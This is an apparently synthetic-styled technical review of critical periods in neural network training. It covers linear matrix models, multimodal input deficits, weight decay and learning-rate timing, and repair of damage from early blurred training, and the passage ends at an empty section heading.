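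A matrix with four entries shows why more training wouldn't help. Suppose that the true matrix has a 1 everywhere but its bottom-right entry is hidden, and that earlier training has left the network with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2, while the true one has rank 1. The three visible entries are already correct, so the gradient is zero and the network will keep predicting −1 for the hidden entry no matter how long it trains. A deep network that started from small weights would tend towards the rank-1 answer, which is 1. If we reveal the hidden entry, the error appears in the loss and gradient descent can correct it.

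This explains why data scarcity matters. With 3,000 or more visible entries, Kleinman and colleagues found no lasting harm from the rank-10 task, however long it lasted. In a depth-three network with 4,000 visible entries, exactly five modes remained at the end of training. Our own rough count fits this result. Specifying a matrix of this size with rank $r$ takes $r(200-r)$ independent numbers, which is 975 for rank 5 and 1,900 for rank 10. Ten modes therefore give the network almost enough freedom to fit 2,000 visible entries with the wrong matrix, but not enough to fit 3,000.

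The relationship between the tasks also matters. With 2,000 visible entries, pre-training on a matrix of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm because it left the network with no surplus modes. Ending the rank-10 task early also did little harm. In a depth-three network, the final solution still had low rank if the switch came within about 10,000 epochs, before many of the modes had developed. Smaller starting weights lengthened this safe period because the modes took longer to grow, but they also made the damage from a long first phase worse relative to training without one.

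Depth also makes surplus modes slower to remove when the data do expose them. If every entry is visible and a mode's target strength is zero, the growth equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dk}{dt} = -D\,k^{3-2/D}$$

We calculate that shrinking the mode from 1 to 0.01 takes $4.6\tau$ at depth one, $50\tau$ at depth two and $116\tau$ at depth three. The same factor that slows the growth of weak modes also slows their disappearance. So a deep network may look permanently damaged when it is only recovering slowly. But when data is scarce, recovery can stop altogether.

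These experiments use the removal design, so they test persistence but not timing. The pathway experiments test timing, but the deficit did not affect accuracy in them. So neither model demonstrates both parts of a critical period in the same experiment.

### Explanations that the linear case makes unnecessary

Units that have shut down can't be the cause here, because a linear unit always passes on its input and always lets a gradient flow back. A falling learning rate isn't necessary either, since the rate was constant in both models. Kleinman and colleagues trained on all the available data at every step, which removes gradient noise. Berariu and colleagues' explanation of the warm-start gap depends on that noise, so it can't apply to the matrix results. Growing confidence in a class couldn't have slowed learning either, because the loss was squared error.

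Vanishing gradients are a less clear case. Kleinman and colleagues include them among the problems that linear networks avoid, but a linear network's gradients can also shrink as they pass through many layers, as Saxe and colleagues describe for ordinary random starting weights. The factor $k^{2-2/D}$ is also one reason weak modes receive small gradients. Still, the linear case shows that critical periods don't require a long chain of layers, because pre-training already did harm at depth two, where each gradient passes through only one other layer.

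Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on a network's depth and the structure of its data. Their models show that depth and data structure can be enough to produce critical periods, but not that they are the main cause in an image classifier, where dead units or small steps could still cause much of the damage. A linear network also can't learn the kind of features an image classifier needs, and Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to become inaccurate once a network's units begin to respond nonlinearly.

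In the matrix experiments, surplus modes persist when many matrices fit the visible entries. Blur may do lasting harm for a similar reason, because many solutions fit the sharp training pictures. If so, the harm should shrink as the number of sharp pictures grows, though even the full CIFAR-10 training set may be too small for a network that can memorize it. Researchers could test this by repeating the blur experiment with training sets of different sizes, keeping the number of steps and the learning rate the same after the blur ends.

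## How does a network lose the ability to combine two inputs?

A network can lose the ability to combine two inputs if, early in training, one is blurry or the two come from unrelated scenes. The network learns to predict the labels without using one of the inputs, or without relating the two, which leaves little error to drive further learning. Kleinman and colleagues found both effects in their 2022 study of multisensory learning. Many current models also rely too much on one type of input, such as text or sound, but few studies have tested whether early training is the cause.

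### Two halves of a picture

Kleinman and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10 picture into a left and a right half, each 16 pixels wide, and sent the halves through separate pathways built from the early layers of ResNet-18. The network added the two outputs and passed the sum through the remaining layers. The halves are equally informative, so any lasting bias toward one of them must come from the deficit.

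In the first experiment, the researchers blurred only the right half, as strongly as in the original blur experiments, and then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. In the second, both halves stayed sharp, but the right half came from a different picture during the deficit, which they call dissociation. The label was equally likely to describe the left or the right picture, and the network had a separate output for each, so it didn't have to infer which picture was labeled. During this deficit, the network could learn to recognize objects from either half, but not how two halves of one object fit together.

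Both deficits lowered final accuracy, and longer ones lowered it more. Blur did more harm than dissociation, and its effect was larger in deeper networks. The researchers report these accuracies only in plots, but describe the losses as much less drastic than the changes inside the network. A constant learning rate of 0.0005 gave similar results, though a rate this low may also hinder recovery.

### Measuring which half a unit uses

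To see those internal changes, the researchers hold one half fixed, swap in many versions of the other, and record how much a unit's output varies. Let $f_i(a,b)$ be the output of unit $i$ when the right half is $a$ and the left half is $b$. The source variance for the right half, $A$, is

$$\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b) = \mathrm{Var}_a\left[f_i(a,b)\right]$$

and $\mathrm{SV}_i(B,a)$ is the same quantity for the left half, $B$. The relative source variance compares them:

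$$\mathrm{RSV}_i(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b) - \mathrm{SV}_i(B,a)}{\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b) + \mathrm{SV}_i(B,a)}$$

Here are four invented units, each tested with three versions of each half:

| Outputs as the right half changes | Outputs as the left half changes | Variances | RSV |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 8/3 and 0 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 8/3 and 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 8/3 and 8/3 | 0 |
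| 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 and 8/3 | −1 |

The first unit responds only to the right half, the last responds only to the left, and the third responds equally to both.

After clean training ended, Kleinman and colleagues measured how much each unit just below the classifier favored one half of the input over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network without a deficit, most values were close to zero, meaning the units responded to both halves. As the blur lasted longer, the values moved towards −1, until the units responded only to the half that had always been sharp. Longer dissociation split the values into two clusters, near −1 and 1, so hardly any units responded to both halves. The researchers compare these patterns to recordings from monkeys raised with a cataract or a squint.

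The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much useful information a pathway carries. The researchers tested for that information in a version of the blur experiment that hid each half from the network 10% of the time during training. After a long enough blur, they could not decode the class from the right pathway.

### When accuracy hides the change

A network whose units have split into two groups can still be accurate. If every unit in the last layer responds to only one half, the score of class $k$ for left half $l$ and right half $r$ is a sum of two separate parts:

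$$s_k(l,r) = g_k(l) + h_k(r)$$

This network can add up evidence, since a bow on the left and a stern on the right both favour "ship". But it can't recognize a class that depends on how the halves go together. Suppose each half shows a 0 or a 1, and the network must decide whether they are the same. If $D(l,r)$ is the score for "same" minus the score for "different", then

$$D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0)$$

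because both sides contain the same four terms. Correct answers would make the left side positive and the right side negative, so the network must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. CIFAR-10 classes seldom depend on combinations like this, which probably explains why dissociation cost so little accuracy.

Video is different because the motion between two frames is not visible in either frame alone. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, an architecture in which each patch of the input can draw on every other patch, to recognize actions from pairs of frames. They used Kinetics-400, a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of action. For 20 of the 120 epochs, the two frames came from different clips and the label described one of them, chosen at random. When this was done early in training, it lowered final test accuracy by up to 20%.

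Unlike the experiments on half-pictures, this one used a sliding window, so it tests the effect of timing. The drop may not come entirely from a failure to use motion, because the early deficit could also have made the network worse at recognizing what each frame shows. The researchers do not report how well the damaged network classified single frames.

### How one input shuts out the other

As in the two-pathway linear networks, the pathways share one error signal, so whatever one learns reduces the error left for the other to learn from. An untrained network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability near 0.1, so the signal for that class is about −0.9. Once the network has learned to give it a probability of 0.99 from the left half alone, the signal is −0.01, about a ninetieth of what the right pathway would have received at the start. A large network can fit its training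 pictures from their left halves even if it would classify new pictures better with both.

If this explanation is right, giving each input its own error signal should help. Huang, Wei and colleagues provide evidence for this in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025). They trained networks on CREMA-D, a set of video clips in which actors express six emotions. With a single shared loss, the network reached 66.6% accuracy overall, but only 35.1% from video alone. Training for 100 epochs instead of 50 raised accuracy from video alone to just 35.4%. Adding a separate loss for each input raised it to 55.2%, and overall accuracy to 70.8%.

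Learning one input can also help a network learn another. A single linear layer with uncorrelated inputs learns each weight independently, so switching off one input doesn't affect the others. Kleinman and colleagues show that it does affect them in a two-layer network, where inputs share singular modes. In their example, switching off a strong input kept the network from learning a weaker one early in training. We calculate that the strongest mode, with a singular value of about 4.4, supplies nearly half of the weaker input's final weight. Without the strong input, the weaker one depends on a mode with a singular value of 1, which initially grows less than a quarter as fast. The linear network still learns the right weights eventually, so this interaction alone can't explain the lasting damage in nonlinear networks.

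### Reconstructing one input from the other

Kleinman and colleagues reasoned that a network would keep learning to relate its inputs if its task always required both. Instead of using action labels, they hid 75% of the patches across the two frames and trained the video transformer to fill them in. A patch hidden in one frame is often visible in the other, so using both frames can reduce an error that would stay large with only one. When the deficit ends and the frames match again, relating them can still reduce the error.

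The researchers pre-trained the network this way for 800 epochs, 200 of them with paired frames from different clips, and then fine-tuned it on action labels for 20 epochs. They found no critical period, whereas the network trained on labels had lost up to 20%. The protection is more impressive because the deficit lasted for a quarter of the pre-training, compared with a sixth of the supervised training.

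But the two networks differed in more than their task. The protected one trained for much longer, at a base learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. It also learned the action labels only from correctly paired frames, so the deficit never interfered with that part of its training. A better test would add a reconstruction loss to ordinary supervised training and change nothing else.

The protected network also shows that divided units aren't necessarily a sign of damage. Even without a deficit, its units formed two clusters, one for each frame, and fine-tuning made them only slightly more balanced. This may be because each output of the transformer's encoder corresponds to a patch in one frame.

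### Early timing in audio-visual networks

A modality is a type of input, such as text, images or sound. *Modal Aphasia* (2025), a study of image memory in multimodal models, distinguishes two meanings of "modality imbalance". In classifiers, it means one input outperforms the others during joint training. In large vision-language models, it means the model relies too heavily on text when answering questions about an image.

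Huang and colleagues tested whether timing matters for the classifier problem. Their method, InfoReg, slows learning in the audio part of the network by penalizing changes from its weights at the end of the previous epoch. It applies this penalty only while the trace of the audio part's Fisher information is rising quickly, a phase they call the prime learning window. They also tested InfoReg and three earlier balancing methods throughout training and, in separate runs, only outside this window. Without balancing, accuracy on CREMA-D was 66.6%.

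| Method | Throughout training | Only in the early window | Only outside the window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OGM | 68.7% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| AGM | 69.7% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| PMR | 66.9% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| InfoReg | 69.0% | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Three of the four methods gave most of their benefit early in training, while PMR made little difference at any time. Like Golatkar and colleagues' experiments with regularization, these results are evidence about when a remedy works. They don't test the effect of a temporary deficit, but they do suggest that the division between inputs becomes harder to change. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks that detect defects using colour images and depth measurements. Early interference did lasting damage, while similar interventions later had little effect.

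Kleinman and colleagues advise against training separate networks on each input and joining them later, because this common practice resembles their dissociation experiments. A more recent result suggests that some separate training may be useful. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) varied how long the audio and video parts of a network trained separately on CREMA-D before joint training. The estimated synergy, meaning the information available only when both inputs are combined, rose with more separate training and then fell.

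### Vision-language models and other large models

Most recent studies of large models show that they rely too much on one input, but don't test whether timing early in training matters. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that models relied too much on text across five modalities. It cites two possible causes: text is denser in information than raw images or sound, and the language part of the model has usually trained on far more data. *Listening without Looking* (2025) found that a video-captioning model relied mainly on sound instead. Training on captions that described both sound and picture reduced this bias, so at least some of it came from what the training task required.

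*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) examines where one model's bias toward vision over sound came from. The model, InternOmni, accepts sound and video, and its training started from the weights of the vision-language model InternVL. When the researchers compared InternOmni's output on video with sound to InternVL's output on video alone, about 71% of the audio-related tokens were unchanged. This suggests that InternOmni inherited the bias from InternVL, but it doesn't show that adding sound earlier would have prevented it.

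Unequal use of inputs is sometimes appropriate. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that a model should rely on each input in inverse proportion to its variance. If two independent estimates of the same quantity have error variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a combined variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better estimate alone.

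A few studies have varied when a language model first receives images. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters did 2% better on average across six tasks if it first received images 80% of the way through pre-training instead of after it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, also found that training on text and images together from the start worked better than adding images later. Models that received images later adjusted their vision components less and relied on patterns already learned from text. The researchers call this "vision laziness", which we would expect if training on text had already removed much of the error.

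Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of up to 3.5 billion parameters and compared schedules with the same total amount of data. Spreading the images across all of training preserved performance on text, but concentrating them at the end gave a lower loss on image captions. That advantage halved with each fourfold increase in model size, and the lower loss did not lead to better scores on vision benchmarks.

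One experiment by Liew and colleagues resembles the removal design, with text-only training in place of the deficit. They trained models on text for different lengths of time and then on captioned images. After the same number of steps on captions, the models had nearly the same caption loss as a model trained on captions from the start. The text-only phase barely helped the models learn captions, but it didn't make captions harder to learn either. This is evidence against a critical period for caption loss, at least over the lengths of text training they tried. However, their models used an image encoder that had already been trained, and a low caption loss doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions that require both text and image.

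## Why do weight decay, augmentation and learning rate matter mainly early?

A network trained without weight decay for its first 50 epochs can end up less accurate, even if weight decay is used for the next 150. Golatkar and colleagues therefore treat missing regularization as a kind of deficit, comparable to blurred images. Their evidence is good for weight decay but much weaker for data augmentation, and the falling learning rate makes both results harder to interpret.

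In the classical view, a regularizer works by changing which solution is optimal. For example, a model with one weight and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ has its minimum at $w=3$. Adding the weight-decay penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ with $\lambda=0.5$ moves the minimum to $w=2$. Gradient descent will end at 2 if the penalty is on at the end of training and at 3 if it is off, whatever happened before. On this view, weight decay that stops halfway through training should have no lasting benefit, and weight decay that starts halfway should work as well as weight decay throughout.

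### Switching weight decay on and off

Golatkar and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and All-CNN, a network with only convolutional layers. In some runs they switched the regularizer off at epoch $t_0$, in others they switched it on at $t_0$, and in the rest they applied it only during a 50-epoch window. Most runs lasted 200 epochs. They varied either weight decay or augmentation and kept the other on throughout.

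Both predictions were wrong. ResNet-18 trained with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5% on CIFAR-10. Stopping weight decay after about 100 epochs did not measurably raise the error, even though the network finished training on a loss without the penalty. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the error to about 7%, even though the network still trained with the penalty for 150 epochs. Starting later than that was no better than never using weight decay. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

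The window experiments show the same decline. The middle column of this table compares how strongly weight decay acted in each window, which follows from the learning-rate schedule.

| Epochs with weight decay | Total shrinkage, relative to the first window | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 50 | 100% | 1.92 points |
| 25 to 75 | 47% | 1.39 points |
| 50 to 100 | 22% | 0.24 points |

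Each step of weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, so the shrinkage per step falls with the learning rate $\eta$. The learning rate here fell by 3% per epoch, so 78% of all the shrinkage in a 200-epoch run happened in the first 50 epochs, and 95% in the first 100. Stopping weight decay at epoch 100 was harmless partly because so little of the shrinkage remained.

The gain isn't proportional to the dose, so dose may not be the whole explanation, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of timing. Golatkar and colleagues found the same pattern with a schedule that cut the learning rate to a tenth every 60 epochs, but that schedule can't separate them either, because about 90% of the shrinkage falls in the first 60 epochs. A constant learning rate would give every window the same dose. They tried a constant rate of 0.001, but the test error was almost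 twice as high as with the other schedules, and they call the result inconclusive.

### Are the late weights simply stuck?

The norm of the weights changed substantially after Golatkar and colleagues switched weight decay off, and also after they switched it on late, so the small late steps had not frozen the weights. If they had, switching weight decay off at epoch 100 would have changed nothing, and we could have learned little about regularization from the experiment. Networks ended at different points in a similar area when weight decay was switched off at epoch 75 or later, but in different regions when it was switched off at epoch 25 or 50.

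The weights were therefore changing, but the network's outputs may have stayed the same, because batch normalization cancels changes in the scale of most layers.

Data augmentation provides better evidence. In the main experiments, a 50-epoch window of augmentation raised accuracy by about the same amount whenever it was applied, including near the end of training. Late training steps were therefore large enough to improve the network.

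### Augmentation is less tied to the start

Weight decay does little or nothing if it starts after the early phase, but augmentation can still help. The usual summary of these experiments, which the paper's abstract encourages, wrongly extends the weight decay result to all regularization. Delaying augmentation did less harm than delaying weight decay, and in networks without batch normalization, augmentation was most useful in the middle of training. Stopping augmentation after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm, so networks can do without it late in training if they had it earlier.

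One likely reason for the difference is that augmentation supplies new information. A mirrored image of a ship is a new example, and a network that has overfitted to the original images can still learn from it. Weight decay adds no examples, so it can only influence which of many solutions the network finds.

Strong augmentation may even be harmful in the first few epochs. In *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) switched off Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures, for the first 15 of 500 epochs and then phased it in. This raised a 34-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.87% to 80.18%, averaged over 11 runs of each kind. Switching Mixup off for 20 epochs later in training changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

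They also report that a slightly longer early break is damaging, but the numbers are erratic. Leaving Mixup off for 20 epochs gave 80.16%, for 25 epochs 76.89%, and for 45 epochs 79.22%. It is hard to see why five more epochs would lower the result by three points and another 20 would reverse most of that drop. A few failed runs could explain the pattern, since each figure averages only three runs and Liu and colleagues saw gradients explode when Mixup started abruptly.

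### A case where early weight decay fails

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, separated timing from dose in very small transformers. The network receives one of 16 symbols and two of eight instructions, which it must apply in turn. Each instruction rearranges the symbols in a fixed way. The network trains on about 70% of the possible instruction pairs and is tested on the rest. It can pass this test by learning each instruction separately, but not by only memorizing the training pairs.

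Test accuracy was 91% with weight decay throughout the 20,000 training steps. It was 15% with weight decay only during the first 5,000 steps or only during the last 5,000, and 74% to 93% with windows of the same length in between. Ali made weight decay four times as strong in these windows to match the full run's total dose. In further runs with equal doses, applying weight decay in the middle of training again worked far better than applying it early.

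The boundary is surprisingly sharp. Starting the window at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%, and starting it at step 400 gave 93%. The window has a fixed length, so a later start also means a later end. The benefit could therefore come from leaving out the first few hundred steps or from continuing slightly past step 5,000. Each average in the main experiments also comes from only three runs.

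Weight decay may therefore matter most while a network is settling on one kind of solution, which happens early in image classifiers but later in this task. However, Ali found no such period in modular arithmetic, where networks generalized about five times faster with a well-chosen constant weight decay than with a temporary one.

### Why a high early learning rate has lasting effects

Weight decay may help early because it makes the first steps larger relative to the weights. In a network with batch normalization, the effective learning rate is

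$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Golatkar and colleagues compared weight decay in epochs 0 to 50 with weight decay in epochs 50 to 100. The early window gave a higher effective learning rate during the first 50 epochs but a lower one for most of the remaining training, and it still produced by far the larger gain. Raising the effective learning rate can't be the only way weight decay works, because its early benefit also appeared without batch normalization. But the comparison suggests that large steps are most useful at the start, and there are several proposals for why.

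One explanation is about curvature. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) use the same stability limit that restores balance between linear pathways, a curvature of $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They assume that curvature rises early in training until it reaches this limit, at what they call the break-even point, and that the instability then keeps it from rising further. A higher learning rate lowers the limit, so it steers the network away from sharply curved regions.

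For learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the formula gives limits of 20 and 200. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the highest measured curvatures were 26 and 211. The agreement is good for such a simple model, but both measurements exceed the limits, and noise from small batches should lower the limits further. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced the largest variation in gradients between batches from 3.30 to 0.68. Curvature peaked at about 60% training accuracy.

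The model doesn't fully explain why the effect lasts. The limit on curvature depends on the current learning rate, so it rises when the rate falls. By then, the network's predictions may be so confident that the curvature is already dropping and never reaches the new limit. Jastrzębski et al. leave the links to generalization and critical periods for future work.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, propose that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns. Suppose the training examples contain two kinds of pattern. One is simple but noisy, so the network needs many examples to learn it well. The other is intricate but nearly identical every time, so the network can memorize it from a few examples. Of these examples, 20% contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the repetitive one, and 60% both.

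With a small learning rate, the network memorizes the repetitive pattern almost at once. It can then classify 80% of the examples, so little error remains on them to drive further learning, and it has to learn the noisy pattern from the other 20%. With a large rate, the steps are too noisy for the network to retain the repetitive pattern, which is intricate, so it first learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the examples. When the rate falls, it learns the repetitive pattern from the examples that contain nothing else. As with the two halves of a picture, whatever the network learns first removes error that would otherwise have led it to learn something else.

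Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network trained with added noise. With a small initial learning rate, the test error is at least of order $p$, the share of examples with only the noisy pattern. With a large initial rate, the error is at most of order $p\sqrt{d/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions for each pattern and $N$ is the number of examples. This bound is much lower than $p$ when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

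They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch to the centre of most pictures. The patch varied slightly with the class, so a network could memorize it. In 20% of training updates the pictures had no patch, in 16% there was only a patch, and in 64% there were both. One network trained at a rate of 0.004 for all 60 epochs. Another started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. These are the accuracies on ordinary pictures without a patch:

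| Training pictures | Small rate throughout | Large rate, then small |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50,000, most with patches | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| 10,000, none with patches | 65% | 76% |
| 50,000, none with patches | 83% | 90% |

With the patches, the network that started with a small learning rate did little better than if it had been trained on only a fifth of the pictures, while the network that started with a larger rate lost only a few points. Both had the same learning rate for the last 30 epochs, so the difference between them came from the first 30.

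Adding noise inside the small-rate network and later reducing that noise raised its accuracy to 81.4%. On unmodified CIFAR-10, the same method gave 89.7% in a single run, compared with 84.9% for a small initial rate alone and 90.4% for a large one. Noise may therefore account for much of the benefit of a large rate. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a case where noise plays no part. The network sees the data once, in a fixed order, and a large rate lets it learn a weak feature shared by many examples, which it barely learns at a small rate.

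These experiments show that a high learning rate at the start of training has lasting effects. They don't test whether the high rate has to come at the start, because the low-rate networks never got a high rate later.

### What the first few thousand steps put in place

A change early in training can have a lasting effect only if it leaves something in the weights that later training builds on. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* examines what that might be. During the first ten steps of training a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. Accuracy reached 55% after one epoch and nearly 80% after 2,000 steps (about five epochs).

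The researchers then altered the weights from step 500 or step 2,000 and retrained the pruned network from there. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the whole benefit of the early training, so their arrangement was essential. Combining the signs from step 500 with the sizes from the random start did no better. The network tolerated a moderate amount of added noise, so the exact values weren't essential.

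The early training didn't require class labels. Training the network for 40 epochs to tell how far each picture had been rotated prepared it about as well as 500 steps of ordinary training. The rotation training took 32 times as long, so labels speed up this phase considerably. However, the changes in this early phase happen over a far shorter time than the critical period for blur.

### Finding the end of the period

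If expensive training methods help only early, stopping them at the right moment would save computation. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, look for that moment in a single run by measuring how far the weights have turned from their random starting direction:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_0\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}$$

Here $w_0$ contains all the initial weights and $w_i$ the weights after epoch $i$. They scale both the epochs and the distances by their maximum values, fit a straight line to five epochs at a time, and declare the period over when the line's angle falls below 45 degrees. If the distance is largest at the end of the run, 45 degrees means the weights are turning at their average speed for the whole run. Using the method during training would then require estimating the maximum in advance.

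To check the signal, Fukase and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of every picture per epoch, then cut this to one. They tested the switch at each of 200 epochs and judged epoch 24 to be the best compromise between accuracy and computation. The signal also indicated epoch 24. This is only limited confirmation, because they chose the 45-degree threshold after initial experiments, and some networks switched at epoch 60 or later were slightly more accurate.

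The reported 59.67% saving in training time is relative to a baseline that uses three copies of each picture for all 200 epochs. With a switch to one copy at epoch 24, the network processes 59% fewer pictures than that baseline, but 24% more than in ordinary training with one copy. Using three copies throughout raised accuracy by only about one point.

Results for a 50-layer ResNet were mixed:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Training time saved |
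|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.32 points | 49.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.36 points | 49.47% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | +1.02 points | 65.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.20 points | 60.31% |
| ImageNet30 | +0.34 points | 61.70% |

The largest possible saving from going back to one copy is 66.7%, so the EuroSAT network must have switched within its first few epochs. It became more accurate, which suggests that the extra copies weren't helping there and that the result can't show when they stop helping. On CIFAR-100, the saving implies a switch at around epoch 50, and accuracy fell by over two points, which suggests that the switch was too early.

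A second use of the signal is more convincing. Fukase and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on all the data until the signal appeared, then on a new random half each epoch. This lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.1 and 2.9 points when they used random halves throughout. Late data still mattered, because when they cut the data to 1% after the signal, restoring the full augmented set for just the final epoch raised accuracy by up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

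The estimated timing depends on which signal is measured. Liu and colleagues compare the total length of all the steps in an epoch with the net distance the weights move, and this ratio peaked at epoch 8. They also measure how far the values in the last hidden layer have moved from their starting point, and this distance peaked between epochs 2 and 5.

The early phase may not end at the same time for every intervention. On CIFAR-10, it lasted about five epochs for pruned networks, 24 for extra augmented copies, about 50 for weight decay and 40 to 60 for blur. Differences in network and learning rate account for some of the spread, but weight decay and augmentation had different time courses even in the same network. A signal that works for one intervention therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

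## Can later training repair the damage?

Later training can repair most of the damage from early training on blurred pictures if the learning rate goes back up when the blur ends. Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training would help, but their damaged networks were trained on sharp pictures only at small learning rates. It is less clear whether a repaired network keeps anything useful from its earlier training or effectively starts again.

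### Raising the learning rate again

In Pawlak's replication, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, beginning with the first blurred epoch. If $\eta$ is the rate when clean training starts, the rates from then on add up to at most $\eta/0.03$, however long training continues. The last column gives this maximum in epochs at the initial rate of 0.1 (our own arithmetic).

| Length of deficit | Learning rate when clean training starts | All later rates combined, in epochs at 0.1 |
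|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 epochs | 0.1 | 33 |
| 40 epochs | 0.030 | 9.9 |
| 100 epochs | 0.0048 | 1.6 |
| 140 epochs | 0.0014 | 0.5 |

If clean training continued forever after 100 epochs of blur, its learning rates would add up to less than those of the control's first two epochs. This sum is only a rough guide to how far the weights can move, because gradient size also matters. But under this schedule, extra epochs soon add almost nothing, so a claim about unlimited further training is much weaker than it seems.

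When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the end of the deficit, the warm-start gap disappeared and the blur gap nearly did. Lower restart values led to steadily less recovery, which is better evidence that the learning rate affects recovery than a single successful run would be. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of deficit was worse than leaving the schedule alone, which makes sense because the schedule would still have been at 0.054 or 0.030.

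Still, this is a short preprint by a single author. Pawlak used one network and one dataset, presents the results as plots, and doesn't say how many runs each point represents. He also doesn't report giving the same reset to a network trained only on sharp pictures. If a second cycle of large steps also helps undamaged networks, the blur did slightly more lasting damage than the comparison suggests.

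This result is compatible with the critical period that Achille and colleagues found at a constant learning rate of 0.001. Their damaged and control networks used the same learning rate on sharp pictures, so the weights learned from blurred pictures must have been a worse starting point than random ones. But that rate was a hundredth of Pawlak's restart value, so larger steps might have moved the network away from that starting point.

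### A face-recognition network that missed the eyes

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A critical period for developing face recognition*, reached a similar conclusion with a different network and task. They trained a 50-layer ResNet to recognize 50 people from 37,000 photographs. In one version, the photographs were at first sharp only around the mouth. They then switched to ordinary photographs at either epoch 15 or epoch 80, and stopped every run at epoch 150.

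A network trained on ordinary photographs throughout reached 87.3% accuracy, and one that switched from blurred to ordinary photographs at epoch 15 reached 84.7%. Switching at epoch 80 brought no improvement over the blurred photographs and could lower accuracy. The late network had 70 epochs left, compared with 135 for the early one, but its low learning rate probably hurt it more. The rate started at 0.01 and halved whenever the network had made no progress for five epochs, so it had fallen below 0.001 by epoch 80. The network kept this small rate after the switch.

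Raising the learning rate after the switch restored learning, and 0.01 worked best. The larger rate caused a bigger drop in accuracy at first but a higher final accuracy, so a researcher who judged the repair after a few epochs would have chosen the wrong rate.

Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that left the rate low. In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Here the teacher was the network trained on ordinary photographs. The student also had to match the teacher's attention maps, which average a layer's outputs across its filters to show where in the picture the layer responds most. The student's loss was

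$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert} \right\rVert + L_{\text{outputs}}$$

where $Q_S^j$ and $Q_T^j$ are the student's and the teacher's maps after the $j$-th group of layers. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the last measures the difference between the two networks' outputs.

The student reached 80.8%, about the same as a network whose rate went up to 0.001 (80.5%) and still well short of the teacher. The researchers also measured how much the eye region contributed to correct answers:

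| Training of the network that first saw sharp mouths | Contribution of the eye region |
|---|---:|
| Switch at epoch 80, low rate | 76.0 |
| Switch at epoch 80, rate raised to 0.001 | 80.1 |
| Switch at epoch 80, rate raised to 0.005 | 89.0 |
| Switch at epoch 80, low rate with distillation | 89.5 |
| Switch at epoch 80, rate raised to 0.01 | 96.5 |
| Switch at epoch 15 | 109.2 |
| Ordinary photographs throughout | 124.5 |

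Even the best late repair closed only about two-fifths of the gap in how the network used the eyes. Distillation did better on this measure than its accuracy would suggest, so more detailed targets can partly make up for small steps. Its practical drawback is that it needs an undamaged network that does the same job.

### What does a repaired network keep?

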